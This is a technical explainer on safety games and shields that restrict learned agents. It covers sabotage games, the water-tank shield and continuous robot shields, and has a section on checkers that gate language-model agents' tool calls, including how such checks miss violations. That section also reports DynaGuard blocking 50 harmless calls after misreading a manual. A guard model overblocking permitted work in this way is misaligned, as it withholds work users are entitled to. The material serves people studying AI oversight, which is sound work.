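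The players in a sabotage game are just as unequal as in a connectivity game. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) describes the saboteur's choices as global and the runner's as local, because the saboteur can delete any edge, while the runner can only use edges that leave its current position. Yet reaching and staying are equally hard to decide, because nobody repairs anything. A graph with 50 edges allows at most 50 deletions, so every play ends soon, and polynomial memory is enough to decide either objective. Unequal powers alone therefore don't make one problem harder than the other. In connectivity games, the large differences arise because the agent can add nodes without limit.

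Gierasimczuk and Thoft also introduce a version in which the runner must make at least *b* moves before it gets stuck. They call this a liveness game, but the requirement is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a runner that gets stuck too early has permanently violated it.

In their concurrent version, both players choose an edge at the same time, and nothing happens if they choose the same one. This timing can decide whether the runner reaches the target. In a graph whose only edge leads from the start to the target, a runner who moves first in a turn-based game reaches the target immediately. In the concurrent game, both players have to choose that edge every round, so the runner never leaves the start. Concurrent plays can therefore go on forever, even though the saboteur can only delete edges.

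#### How much redundancy a runner needs

*Maker-Breaker Sabotage Game* (Jakovac, Klavžar and colleagues, 2026) studies a runner that chooses where to start, may not use an edge twice, and tries to visit as many nodes as possible. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, the runner can guarantee visiting only two, because after its first move there is only one way forward and the saboteur deletes it. If each of the 1,000 nodes is linked directly to every other, the runner can visit 999.

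The runner does much worse on a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two nodes. Jakovac and colleagues prove that the number of nodes the runner can visit depends on the tallest complete binary tree inside the network, one that splits in two at every step until it ends. The saboteur always deletes the edge to the best branch, so the runner gets the second-best one. To be sure of *k* more moves, the runner needs two branches that each guarantee *k* − 1 moves. The size of the tree it needs doubles with each additional move, so even the best tree on 1,000 nodes guarantees only 10 visits.

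The ring and the tree are both connected, so a path search would find a route to every node in either one. But the agent needs a spare option at each step, as in the relay example.

#### Damage that moves

Brihaye and colleagues also consider temporary failures. Their saboteur spreads a budget over the edges, and each turn it can place one unit or move one to another edge. The units can stand for delays on a railway, where crews repair one track while another fails. The runner never stops travelling and tries to keep its costs low.

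Since old damage disappears, plays no longer end. Even deciding whether the runner can avoid every damaged edge forever is EXPTIME-complete, which makes it harder than the ordinary sabotage game unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME. But Brihaye and colleagues show that the problem takes only polynomial time when the budget is fixed. A program can then include the current arrangement of damage in the state. Two units on 100 edges, for example, have at most 10,000 arrangements.

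#### Damage the agent can't see

The difficulty also depends on what the runner knows. *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* (Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2023) describes a game in which the saboteur moves through the network along its own edges and can delete nodes it passes. The runner, here called the traveller, has to reach a target without stepping on a deleted node.

| Deletions the saboteur can make | What the traveller sees | Deciding whether the traveller can win |
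|---|---|---|
| no limit | all, some or none of the deleted nodes | PSPACE-complete |
| a fixed number | all deleted nodes | polynomial time |
| a fixed number | no deleted nodes | PSPACE-complete |
| a fixed number | only some, such as those next to it | EXPTIME-complete |

The last row holds even if the saboteur can delete only one node. The traveller must treat each node the saboteur has visited as possibly deleted until it can check, and a network with *n* nodes has up to 2^*n* sets of possibly deleted nodes. The problem is easier to decide if the saboteur has no limit on deletions, because the game then ends after a polynomial number of rounds.

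Raju and colleagues avoid an even larger search by leaving the true positions of the deleted nodes out of the state. The state records the suspect nodes and the deletions the traveller has discovered. When the traveller comes close enough to see a suspect node, the saboteur decides then whether it is deleted. This makes the problem an ordinary reachability game with full information, so the attractor method finds a winning strategy for the traveller if there is one.

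### Lasting damage in a shield's game

Suppose a system has *m* parts that can fail, such as motors, doors or charging stations. Each part either works or doesn't, so there are 2^*m* patterns of damage. If the state includes the current pattern, failures and repairs become ordinary moves in a finite game, and all the earlier results on finite games apply. The shield is a table with one row for each combination of original state and damage pattern, so using it requires knowing which parts have failed.

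The drawback is the size of the table. For the drone's grid of 100 cells, ten parts give 102,400 combinations and thirty parts give more than 100 billion. Limiting failures to at most two of the thirty parts leaves only 466 failure patterns and 46,600 combinations. The guarantee then covers only plays with at most two failures, and the model must exclude a third failure from the environment's moves, as with the limit on gusts.

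If nobody can repair the parts, the designer can also solve the game in stages. The program starts with the patterns in which the most parts have failed and works back towards the undamaged system. Each pattern gives its own safety game on the original graph. A further failure always leads to a pattern that the program has already solved, so it can look up whether that failure would be fatal. The total work is about the same, but the program doesn't have to hold the whole game in memory. This order doesn't work with repairs, because a repair can lead to a pattern that the program hasn't solved yet.

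A shield that ignores future damage can let the agent reach a state where further damage would make a safety violation unavoidable. Suppose the drone must never run out of battery and has two charging stations. In the undamaged game, it is safe as long as it can reach one of them. If one station may fail at any moment, the drone may need enough charge to fly to the first station, find that it has just failed, and continue to the second. The shield therefore has to turn the drone back earlier, while both stations are still working.

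If the agent can add parts without limit, for example by starting new virtual servers whenever an attacker disables old ones, the game has infinitely many states. The results on connectivity games show that no program can decide all games of this kind. Individual games can still be easy to decide, and the relay example takes only a few lines.

A designer can often avoid the problem by capping the number of parts in the model. The capped game is finite, and the cap only takes moves away from the agent, so a strategy that wins the capped game also wins the original one. In the relay example, a cap of two relays is enough. If the agent loses the capped game, it might still win with a higher cap, but there is no general way to calculate how high the cap would have to be. The agent can win some games only with an unlimited supply of parts. One example is a safety game built from a machine that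 runs forever and keeps using more tape.

### Five hosts under attack

The network games of Hsain and Almuhammadi have a fixed set of parts that can be damaged and repaired. The reference network has five computers, or hosts: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts in the gateway. On each turn, it can spread from a compromised host to a clean one along a link, or destroy a host that it has compromised. The defender can look for intrusions, isolate a host, reconnect an isolated host in a clean state, or repair a destroyed one.

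The safety rule requires that the database and the backup server are never both compromised or destroyed, and that at least three hosts stay active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed. The attacker can use its destroy action at most twice. Each host has five possible conditions, which gives 3,125 combinations. The game state also includes whose turn it is and the memory needed for the safety rule and the attacker's limit, which brings the total to 150,000 states. A laptop can solve the game almost instantly.

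Each of the four variants changes one thing. Two have different links, one has a stronger attacker, and one has a weaker safety rule. The defender can guarantee safety in all five games, but the average share of clean hosts when the trained attacker and defender play each other varies widely from game to game.

| Network | States in the winning region | Share of defender actions the shield allows | Clean hosts |
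|---|---|---|---|
| reference, 6 links | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| more links, 13 in total | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| one link removed, 5 in total | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |
| no limit on destroy actions | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| only two hosts must stay active | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |

The network with 13 links has the lowest share of clean hosts and the one with 5 links has the highest, but their winning regions differ by only 548 states and their shields are almost equally permissive. The removed link is a forgotten VPN connection from the gateway to the workstation, which lets the attacker bypass the web server.

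Links have so little effect on the winning region because the defender can isolate or repair any host without them. The attacker can eventually reach every host in both networks, but it gets there faster with more links. When the VPN link is removed from the reference network, the number of states from which the attacker needs three or four moves to force a violation falls from 640 to 512. The number from which it needs only one or two doesn't change. Faster spreading keeps more hosts compromised but rarely breaks the safety rule, which allows the gateway, the web server and the workstation to all be compromised while the database and the backup server are clean.

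Links can affect the winning region in other networks. In 90 randomly generated networks, some of which cut the attacker off from a host entirely, the region was usually smaller when there were more links.

For a designer who cares about clean hosts, the size of the winning region can be a misleading way to compare networks, because the one with the smaller region can keep more hosts clean. An attacker with unlimited destroy actions shrinks the region more than the extra links do and forces the shield to forbid more than half of the defender's actions on average. But the defender still keeps 47.5% of the hosts clean, more than twice as many as in the network with 13 links. The attacker can destroy only hosts it has already compromised, so destroying a host never reduces the number of clean ones.

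The percentages are less certain than the safety verdicts. They come from ten training runs per network, averaged over the last 200 of 3,000 episodes, and neither player is guaranteed to have found its best strategy. The runs differ little compared with the gap between the two networks, whose 95% intervals are 21.6% to 23.7% and 79.4% to 82.1%. The percentages also depend on the set-up, in which a new attack starts with probability 10% whenever all hosts are clean. A designer who needs a guaranteed minimum number of clean hosts can add that requirement to the safety rule and solve the game again.

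## How is a solved game turned into a shield around a learned agent?

Solving a safety game gives a set of winning states. To use that set as a shield, a designer also needs a way to tell which game state the running system is in and a rule for which actions to allow there. Alshiekh and colleagues provide both and illustrate their method with a hot-water tank.

A learned controller opens and closes the valve that fills the tank. It should spend as little energy on heating as possible. Energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, so the controller has to learn by trial and error. The engineer does know the physical limits and the rules:

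- The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry.
- With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. With the valve closed, nothing flows in.
- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second.
- After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear.

### From rules to a game

The construction has five steps.

1. Write the rules as a safety automaton. At each step, the automaton reads an observation (here, the water level) and the chosen action, and it moves to an error state once the system has broken a rule. For the tank, it has to track the valve's setting and how many more seconds the valve must keep it.
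2. Write down what the environment can do as a second automaton, the abstraction. It reads the same observations and actions, and it fails if it reads something the engineer considers impossible, such as a level that rises while the valve is closed. It must accept every sequence that the real tank can produce.
3. Combine the two automata into a game whose states are pairs, one state from each automaton. In each step, the environment chooses the observation and the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the system never breaks a rule, or if the abstraction fails first.
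4. Compute the winning region with the attractor method.
5. In each state, allow an action only if every possible next state is winning.

At run time, the shield feeds the real observations and actions to the same two automata to track the current state of the game. A post-shield replaces a blocked action with a fixed allowed one. If the agent submits a ranked list, the post-shield instead uses the first allowed action on the list.

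Alshiekh and colleagues use a single error state to represent all states in which the system has broken a rule, and a single "paradise" state to represent all states in which the abstraction has failed. The agent always wins from the paradise state. The tank's game then has 602 states, and computing the shield takes less than a second.

### The tank's thresholds by hand

The tank game is simple enough to solve by hand. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second, because the inflow is always at least as large as the outflow. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre per second. The automaton treats levels from 1 to 99 litres as safe.

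| Valve | Seconds it must still keep this setting | Winning levels (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| open | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |

For example, if the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, the level can rise by 4 litres, so any level above 95 litres is losing. Once the valve is free to switch, every safe level is winning, because closing the valve at 99 litres stops the rise and opening it at 1 litre stops the fall.

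The table implies that the shield must forbid opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4. If the agent opens a closed valve that is free to switch, up to 2 litres flow in during the first second, and the valve must then stay open for two more. The level may be at most 95 after the first second, so it may be at most 93 when the valve opens. If the agent closes an open valve, the tank can lose 1 litre in the first second and must then hold at least 3, so it must hold at least 4 when the valve closes. As a check, over all three seconds the level can rise to at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres after opening, and fall no lower than 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 litre after closing.

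A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, because the next reading is at most 99. The valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow.

The shield also forces a few actions. If an open valve is free to switch at 98 or 99 litres, the agent has to close it, and if a closed valve is free to switch at 1 litre, the agent has to open it. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent can choose either setting whenever the valve is free to switch. Counting levels in whole litres, only nine combinations of a safe level and a valve condition are lost.

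### Why the shield is correct and blocks no more than it must

**The shield is correct.** By the earlier proof for safety games, if the game starts in a winning state, the agent always has an action that keeps the play in the winning region. The shield therefore always has an action to offer, and the play never leaves the region. In every state of the region, either the rules hold or the abstraction has already failed. So the system can break a rule only after the environment does something that the abstraction excludes.

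**The shield interferes as little as possible.** It blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation in finitely many moves, using only behaviour that the abstraction allows. A system that picks each observation uniformly at random from those the abstraction allows is consistent with everything the shield has observed so far. If the agent took the blocked action in that system, then whatever it did next, the observations would have a positive probability of matching the environment's winning moves and leading to a violation. So any shield that guarantees safety in every system covered by the abstraction has to block the action.

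The second proof depends on the abstraction. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, since the level would reach at most 98.5. The shield still forbids this because the abstraction allows an inflow of 2 litres per second. A tighter abstraction would give the agent more freedom, but the engineer would have to be sure it is true.

### When learning still converges

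Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any MDP, given enough training. With a shield, they converge to the best policy the shield allows, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. Each of its states pairs an environment state with a shield state.

The argument requires the learner to see the shield's state as well as the environment's. For the tank, that includes how much longer the valve must keep its setting. The learner can ignore the shield's state if the only rule is an invariant and the current environment state determines the abstraction's state. The argument also requires that the shield's way of choosing replacement actions not change over time. A post-shield may choose at random, but the probabilities must stay fixed.

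When a post-shield replaces an action, the learner can either record a penalty for the original action or credit it with the replacement's reward. In either case, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones:

- In a grid of 15 by 9 cells with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions per step and received no penalties for replaced actions found the best path.
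- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Its shield knew only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing but didn't change the score.
- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

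### When reality leaves the abstraction

The agent wins the game if the environment does something the abstraction excludes. Otherwise the environment could win by doing something assumed to be impossible, just as the wind could win by gusting a fourth time in the earlier example. The shield's safety guarantee therefore no longer holds once the real environment does such a thing.

Suppose a pressure surge raises the inflow to 3 litres per second just after the agent has opened the valve with the tank at 93 litres. After one second the level may be 96, although the abstraction allows at most 95. The game then moves to the paradise state, where every action is winning, so the shield stops blocking actions and the tank can overflow two seconds later.

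The shield might not detect the surge. If 3 litres flow in and 1 litre flows out, the level rises by 2 litres, which the abstraction allows. If the outflow then stops, the next reading may already be too high.

A move to the paradise state proves that the model is wrong, so an engineer can use it to trigger an alarm or a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed action such as braking or landing whenever the system leaves the winning region. The proof of correctness doesn't cover what happens after that. The article also notes that a shield can keep a vehicle out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle.

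GR(1) specifications, in which the agent's guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment, have the same weakness. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) notes that when an assumption fails, the agent wins even if it meets none of its guarantees. The paper combines a strategy computed in advance with adaptation at run time, so that the agent still meets as many guarantees as possible.

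### A second drone that tries to collide

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests an absolute shield on a grid with two drones. The learning agent controls the first, which must deliver packages without hitting a building or the second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone tries to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds however the second drone behaves. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for each step.

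Over five training runs, the agent with a pre-shield never violated safety and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many violations. Avoiding the second drone is the hard part of this task, and because the shield handles it, the shielded agent only has to learn the route.

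The shield's model describes the same simulated grid in which the agent trains, so the experiment shows only what a shield can do when its model is right.

### Generating the model automatically

Writing the model takes expertise that many researchers in reinforcement learning don't have. Pranger and Könighofer therefore built a toolchain around MiniGrid, a popular library of small grid worlds. Their extension, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery tiles and other moving actors, and it generates a formal model from each grid world. A second library, TempestPy, computes the shield and connects it to standard training software. A researcher needs three steps:

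1. Generate the model with a single function call.
2. Compute the risk of every action in every state, once, before training.
3. Wrap the training environment so that the agent sees only the allowed actions.

If no action in a state meets the required safety level, the shield allows only the least risky actions. For an absolute shield with a correct model, this happens only if the agent starts in a lost state.

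In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by another actor. The actor followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield's model allowed it to move adversarially. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the actor. Without it, the agent never learned to avoid the actor, and the number of catches rose steadily throughout training. The unshielded agent did eventually learn in the test with two drones, so the benefit of a shield depends on how hard it is to learn to avoid the danger.

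The toolchain generates the model from the training environment, so the two always match. This removes a common cause of error in simulations, but a real robot has no source code to generate a model from. The current tools also list every state explicitly, which limits them to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods.

### Shields for continuous systems

A robot that can turn by any angle and drive any distance up to some limit has infinitely many states and actions. One approach is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and solve an ordinary game on them. The game must account for the moves from every point in a cell, so larger cells make the shield block more actions that are actually safe. Using smaller cells reduces this problem but makes the game larger.

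*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the continuous values. Its shield consists of a solver and a set of rules written as formulas. If the agent's action breaks a rule, the solver looks for another action that satisfies all the rules. In the paper's navigation task, a robot uses a lidar (a laser scanner) to measure distances in a fixed set of directions. For example, the rules forbid a right turn when certain readings are too low, and they limit how far the robot may drive forward.

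Rules that are each reasonable can together leave the robot with no allowed action. Before deploying the shield, Kim and colleagues therefore check whether some action satisfies all the rules for every observation and every state of the shield's memory. Logicians call this property realizability. It is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that the rules can hold in at least one case. If the check fails, the engineer has to change the rules.

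In the terms of safety games, the check tests whether a given set of states is enforceable. If the set is too large to enforce, solving the game finds its largest enforceable subset. The simpler check is enough for this robot because its model has no momentum, so the robot can stop at any step. A car heading for a cliff would need rules that already account for its braking distance.

The check may never finish if rules can refer to past values without limit. Kim and colleagues allow only rules for which the current values and the action determine the relevant next values, and they prove that the check then always gives an answer.

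#### Why 500 tests were not enough

With only the collision rules, the robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle. Kim and colleagues added a rule that forbids the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place. This rule can conflict with the collision rules, because a robot in a narrow corner may have recently taken every action that avoids a collision.

How often the shield runs out of actions depends on how finely the rule divides the actions and how many steps it remembers. With 3 classes of actions and a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 classes and the same memory, it never ran out in the tests, but the check found that it still could. Even if the episodes are independent, 500 without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6% per episode.

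Kim and colleagues tested five agents with a version that passed the check. The most dangerous was a trained agent without access to its lidar readings.

| Shield for the agent without lidar | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 78% |
| collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| collision and repetition rules | 47% | 1% |
| the same, with the safe action closest to the agent's choice | 69% | 1% |

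The remaining collisions happened because the lidar measures only some directions. The check covers every possible reading, but an obstacle that no reading shows is outside the model. More sensors could prevent these collisions. The solver can also take too long to find a replacement action, and Kim and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Shields around language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that books a flight or issues a refund. Training can make harmful calls less likely, but *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that training cannot guarantee a probabilistic model will never make one. In 2026, several groups therefore built components that check each call before it runs. Some papers call these components shields, although most of the components don't solve a game.

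#### A solved game

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds and solves a game based on a written manual, such as a company's rules for business trips. A group of language models translates the manual into temporal logic and tests the translation on example cases. A program then turns the formulas into a finite game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. Solving the game shows which calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also shows which calls bring the task closer to completion, and the shield suggests these to the agent.

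One of the manual's rules requires the agent to check the distance before it books any travel. At the start, booking a train or a flight is therefore unsafe, while checking the distance is allowed. If the result is below 500 km, booking a flight on that route stays unsafe for the rest of the task.

The game that MENTOR solves covers only which tools the agent calls and in what order. The details of a call, such as "business class", can be arbitrary text, so a separate solver checks them against the rules and the history.

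Anand and colleagues measure the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in each of five runs. On a set of IT tasks, the shield raised this share from 62% to 77% for GPT-5.4 mini. On a set of banking tasks, it raised the share from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1, a much smaller model.

These results are much worse than the zero violations in the drone experiments, partly because the measure also counts unfinished tasks. The guarantee is also weaker. The translation of a rule may be wrong, and another language model has to interpret tool results written in plain text. If that model classifies a distance of 400 km as "over 500 km", the shield follows the wrong branch of the game. The shield also lets the agent end an unfinished task after a fixed number of calls, 25 in the IT tests.

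#### Rule filters

*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed call against policies written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The policies can refer to earlier actions and to the state of the company's database. The proofs make the check reliable, but the system doesn't solve a game about how the environment might respond later.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which turns each rule into an automaton that follows the agent's calls. ContrAgent blocks a call only if every possible continuation would break a rule. A game-based shield blocks a call if the environment could then force a violation, so it can intervene much earlier.

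Suppose an agent that takes a database offline must bring it back within three calls, but may bring it back only after a backup has succeeded. If there is no backup yet, ContrAgent's test still allows the agent to take the database offline because, like a path search, it only requires that the next backup might succeed. If the backup then fails twice, the agent can no longer obey both rules. A game-based shield, like an attractor computation, accounts for such failures, so it would make the agent complete the backup first.

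*SiLR* (2026) simulates each proposed action only one step ahead. It addresses a different problem, how to recover after a violation. If several components are already outside their limits and no single action can fix them all, a filter that requires a fully safe next state blocks every repair. SiLR therefore grades the remaining violations instead of requiring that none remain.

| System | How it decides | Solved game? |
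|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | game for the order of calls, solver for their details | yes, for the order |
| LeanGuard | policies in Lean | no |
| ContrAgent | automaton that detects permanent violations | no |
| SiLR | simulation of one step | no |
| AgentSpec | hand-written or generated rules | no |
| DynaGuard | judgement of a language model | no |

Anand and colleagues tested the last two systems in the table alongside their own. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it had misread the manual. AgentSpec applied its rules consistently but gave the agent no guidance on what to do instead, and in 5 of 20 runs of another task, the agent never booked a flight.

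A rule filter is often good enough. If each rule concerns only the current call and the past, and the agent can always stop without breaking a rule, then no tool result can leave the agent without a permitted action. Solving a game becomes necessary when a call creates an obligation that the agent may later be unable to meet.

### Three objections

**A shield needs a model of the environment, even though the agent is learning because nobody has a complete one.** Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but consider it unavoidable. If an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, a shield without any model cannot determine which actions to block. The model can be much simpler than the environment, though. The tank's shield needs no information about energy use, and the car's shield doesn't need the car's exact position. *Safe Multi-Agent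 Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of rescue robots whose shield uses a rough map from satellite images while the robots learn the details of the terrain.

This is a good reply to the claim that a shield makes learning pointless, though it doesn't show that a particular model is correct. An engineer can measure a tank's largest inflow, but listing everything a pedestrian or a website might do is much harder.

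**A shield may keep the agent from learning something useful.** *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and that a restrictive shield can prevent it from finding the best policy. The usual reply is that shielded agents mostly learn faster, because they spend their training on behaviour they can use. The experiments in this section support that, but they used small simulated tasks and were mostly run by researchers who develop shields. If the best policy involves some risk, an absolute shield excludes it by design, as in the wind experiment, whereas a probabilistic shield can allow it.

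**The game may be too large to solve.** According to the same article, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but many real applications are larger. Leaving out features that don't affect safety helps, but not enough when many agents share a space. One drone on a grid of 100 cells has 100 positions, while four drones have 100 million joint positions and 256 joint choices of heading.

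ElSayed-Aly and colleagues confirm that the computation needed for a single shield covering all agents grows exponentially with their number. They instead divide the joint state space among several smaller shields. Each shield monitors only the agents in its part, and agents join and leave shields as they move. In six test problems, both designs prevented all safety violations during training without making the learned policies worse, and the divided shields scaled better to more agents. Dividing the state space works when danger is local, as with collisions. A rule such as "at least three drones must always have enough charge to return" depends on all the drones at once, so separate shields would have to coordinate to enforce it.

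## Can a shield make the agent reach a goal as well as stay safe?

A shield that only blocks unsafe moves cannot make a drone deliver its package. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from the safety part of a specification and leave the rest of the task to the learning agent. If the training went badly, the drone may circle over the same block forever without making an unsafe move. To enforce the delivery, a shield has to overrule a safe move at some point and force a different one.

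### Harmless moves that never arrive

Suppose the agent has to reach state 7 in the seven-state graph. The earlier shield, which blocks the moves from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, keeps it in states 1, 2 and 7. The agent can still force a visit to 7 after moving from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, but if it repeats those two moves forever, it never reaches 7.

An agent can fail to reach a goal by postponing its arrival forever, without ever making a move that puts the goal out of reach. In a safety game, every violation occurs at a definite step, and the shield can block the move that would make it unavoidable.

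A maximally permissive strategy may allow several moves per state, and it contains every winning strategy and no losing one. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) prove in *Permissive strategies* that every safety game has one, which allows exactly the moves that stay in the winning region. They also prove that any game with a maximally permissive strategy is essentially a safety game, because the agent wins every play that stays in its winning region.

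The seven-state graph shows why. The agent can win by making any finite number of detours to state 2 and then moving to 7. A strategy that allows all of these plays must always allow another detour, so it also allows the agent to alternate between 1 and 2 forever, which loses. A shield can limit the number of detours, but a higher limit is always possible and more permissive.

### What a permissive strategy can still cover

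Bernet and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement, calling a strategy permissive if it wins and allows every play that some positional winning strategy allows. Such a strategy exists in every parity game, a class that includes reachability games, and needs only finite memory.

Adding counters to the state, and making the agent lose if a counter overflows, turns the original game into a safety game. The maximally permissive strategy for this safety game is a permissive strategy for the original game. For a single target in a graph with *n* states, this is the earlier safety game with a deadline of *n* − 1 moves. That deadline is long enough because an agent following a positional winning strategy never visits a state twice before reaching the target. If it did, the environment could repeat the loop forever.

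In the seven-state graph the limit is six moves, so an agent that starts in state 1 can make at most two detours. The only positional winning strategy goes straight from 1 to 7, so the theorem guarantees only this direct route. The two detours are allowed because of the counter's size. In a similar example, Bernet and colleagues point out that a permissive strategy could allow the agent to pass through an undesirable state fewer than five times, where five is an arbitrary number.

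In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011), Bouyer, Markey and colleagues instead give each blocked move a penalty and count a strategy as more permissive if its average penalty per step is lower. A most permissive winning strategy always exists under this measure.

A designer may not want such a shield, however. Suppose the agent must return to state 7 again and again, and the shield forces it to return after 10 moves, then after another 100, then another 1,000, and so on. The shield intervenes so rarely that its average penalty is zero, whereas intervening at any fixed interval would make the average positive. The agent meets the requirement, but the waits between visits grow without limit. Bouyer and colleagues describe the same effect in a game with average rewards, where only a strategy with infinite memory is optimal.

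### What a monitor can enforce

Security researchers studied a similar problem before anyone built shields for learned agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider considers monitors that check a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. He proves that they can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has access only to the current run so far, so it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

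One of his examples is the availability of a shared resource. Requiring that nobody waits longer than a fixed time is a safety property, but requiring only that nobody waits forever is not, because any wait might end at the next moment.

Even so, a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce the time limit, since stopping the program doesn't give anyone the resource. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish between actions a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

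#### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study a stronger kind of monitor called an edit automaton, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Suppose the rule is that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions, while the program continues as if they had happened. When the program performs the audit, the monitor releases everything at once. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, which counts as obeying the rule.

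This method works for renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), these are the same as response properties, which typically require something to happen again and again.

The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program could open file 2 before closing file 1, open file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions.

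Holding actions back also takes memory. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that a finite automaton can describe.

A shield for a drone can't use this method of withholding actions until the goal is reached, because the drone has to fly to reach its destination. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their example, a program sends an email and waits for a reply, which won't come if the monitor only pretends to send the email.

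In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies this to language-model agents that call tools. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent confirms it, but a gate that has to decide before each irreversible action can't wait for the confirmation. If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. Ray proves that a gate that never interferes with a compliant agent can enforce only safety properties, even if it may substitute other actions.

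A shield that enforces a goal must therefore sometimes overrule an agent that would have reached the goal by itself. Unlike Schneider's monitor, the shield can choose the agent's moves, and the solved game shows which moves lead to the goal. The remaining problem is when to intervene. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this the main question, since any intervention may be premature.

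### Setting a deadline

With a deadline, the shield can wait until the last possible moment to intervene. "Reach state 7 within *r* moves" is a safety property, so the game has a maximally permissive strategy once the state includes the number of moves left.

Suppose the agent is in state 1 with *r* moves left. Going straight to 7 takes one move. Going to 2 first takes three, because the agent must return to 1 before moving to 7. The shield therefore allows the detour only if *r* is at least 3. With 11 moves left, the agent can make up to five detours, and then the shield forces the move to 7. No shield that guarantees this deadline can allow more detours.

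If the agent has to visit the target repeatedly, the shield resets the count at each visit. The shortest deadline that works in the seven-state graph is then three moves, because the environment can move from state 7 to state 2.

Adding a deadline makes the game larger and the requirement stricter than the original goal. The shield treats a drone that would arrive one minute late like one that would never arrive. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, the shield takes over as soon as the remaining time equals the longest the environment could make the trip last, so on a calm day it may overrule an agent that still has plenty of time.

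### Relying on exploration

A shield can also block only the moves after which the agent could no longer force a visit to the goal, and leave the visit itself to chance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is enough for the agent to reach the goal if it explores, for example with an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value.

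With ε = 0.1, the agent picks at random in 10% of its visits to state 1, and half of those picks lead to 7. Each visit therefore has at least a 5% chance of leading to the target, even if the agent prefers the detour. After 100 visits, the chance that the agent has not reached the target is at most 0.6%, and it approaches zero as play continues.

On a larger graph, the same guarantee can be useless in practice. Suppose the drone needs 20 particular moves in a row, has four headings to choose from, and prefers a wrong one at every step. With ε = 0.1, the probability that it makes all 20 moves is about 10⁻³². It will still arrive eventually with probability 1, but the expected wait is far too long to be practical. The guarantee also no longer holds if the designer switches off exploration after training.

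### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a large set of winning strategies by a short list of conditions on moves. A strategy template contains three kinds of condition:

- The agent must never make an unsafe move.
- It may make a co-live move for a while, but must eventually stop making it.
- If it keeps returning to states where a live group offers a move, it must use some move from that group again and again.

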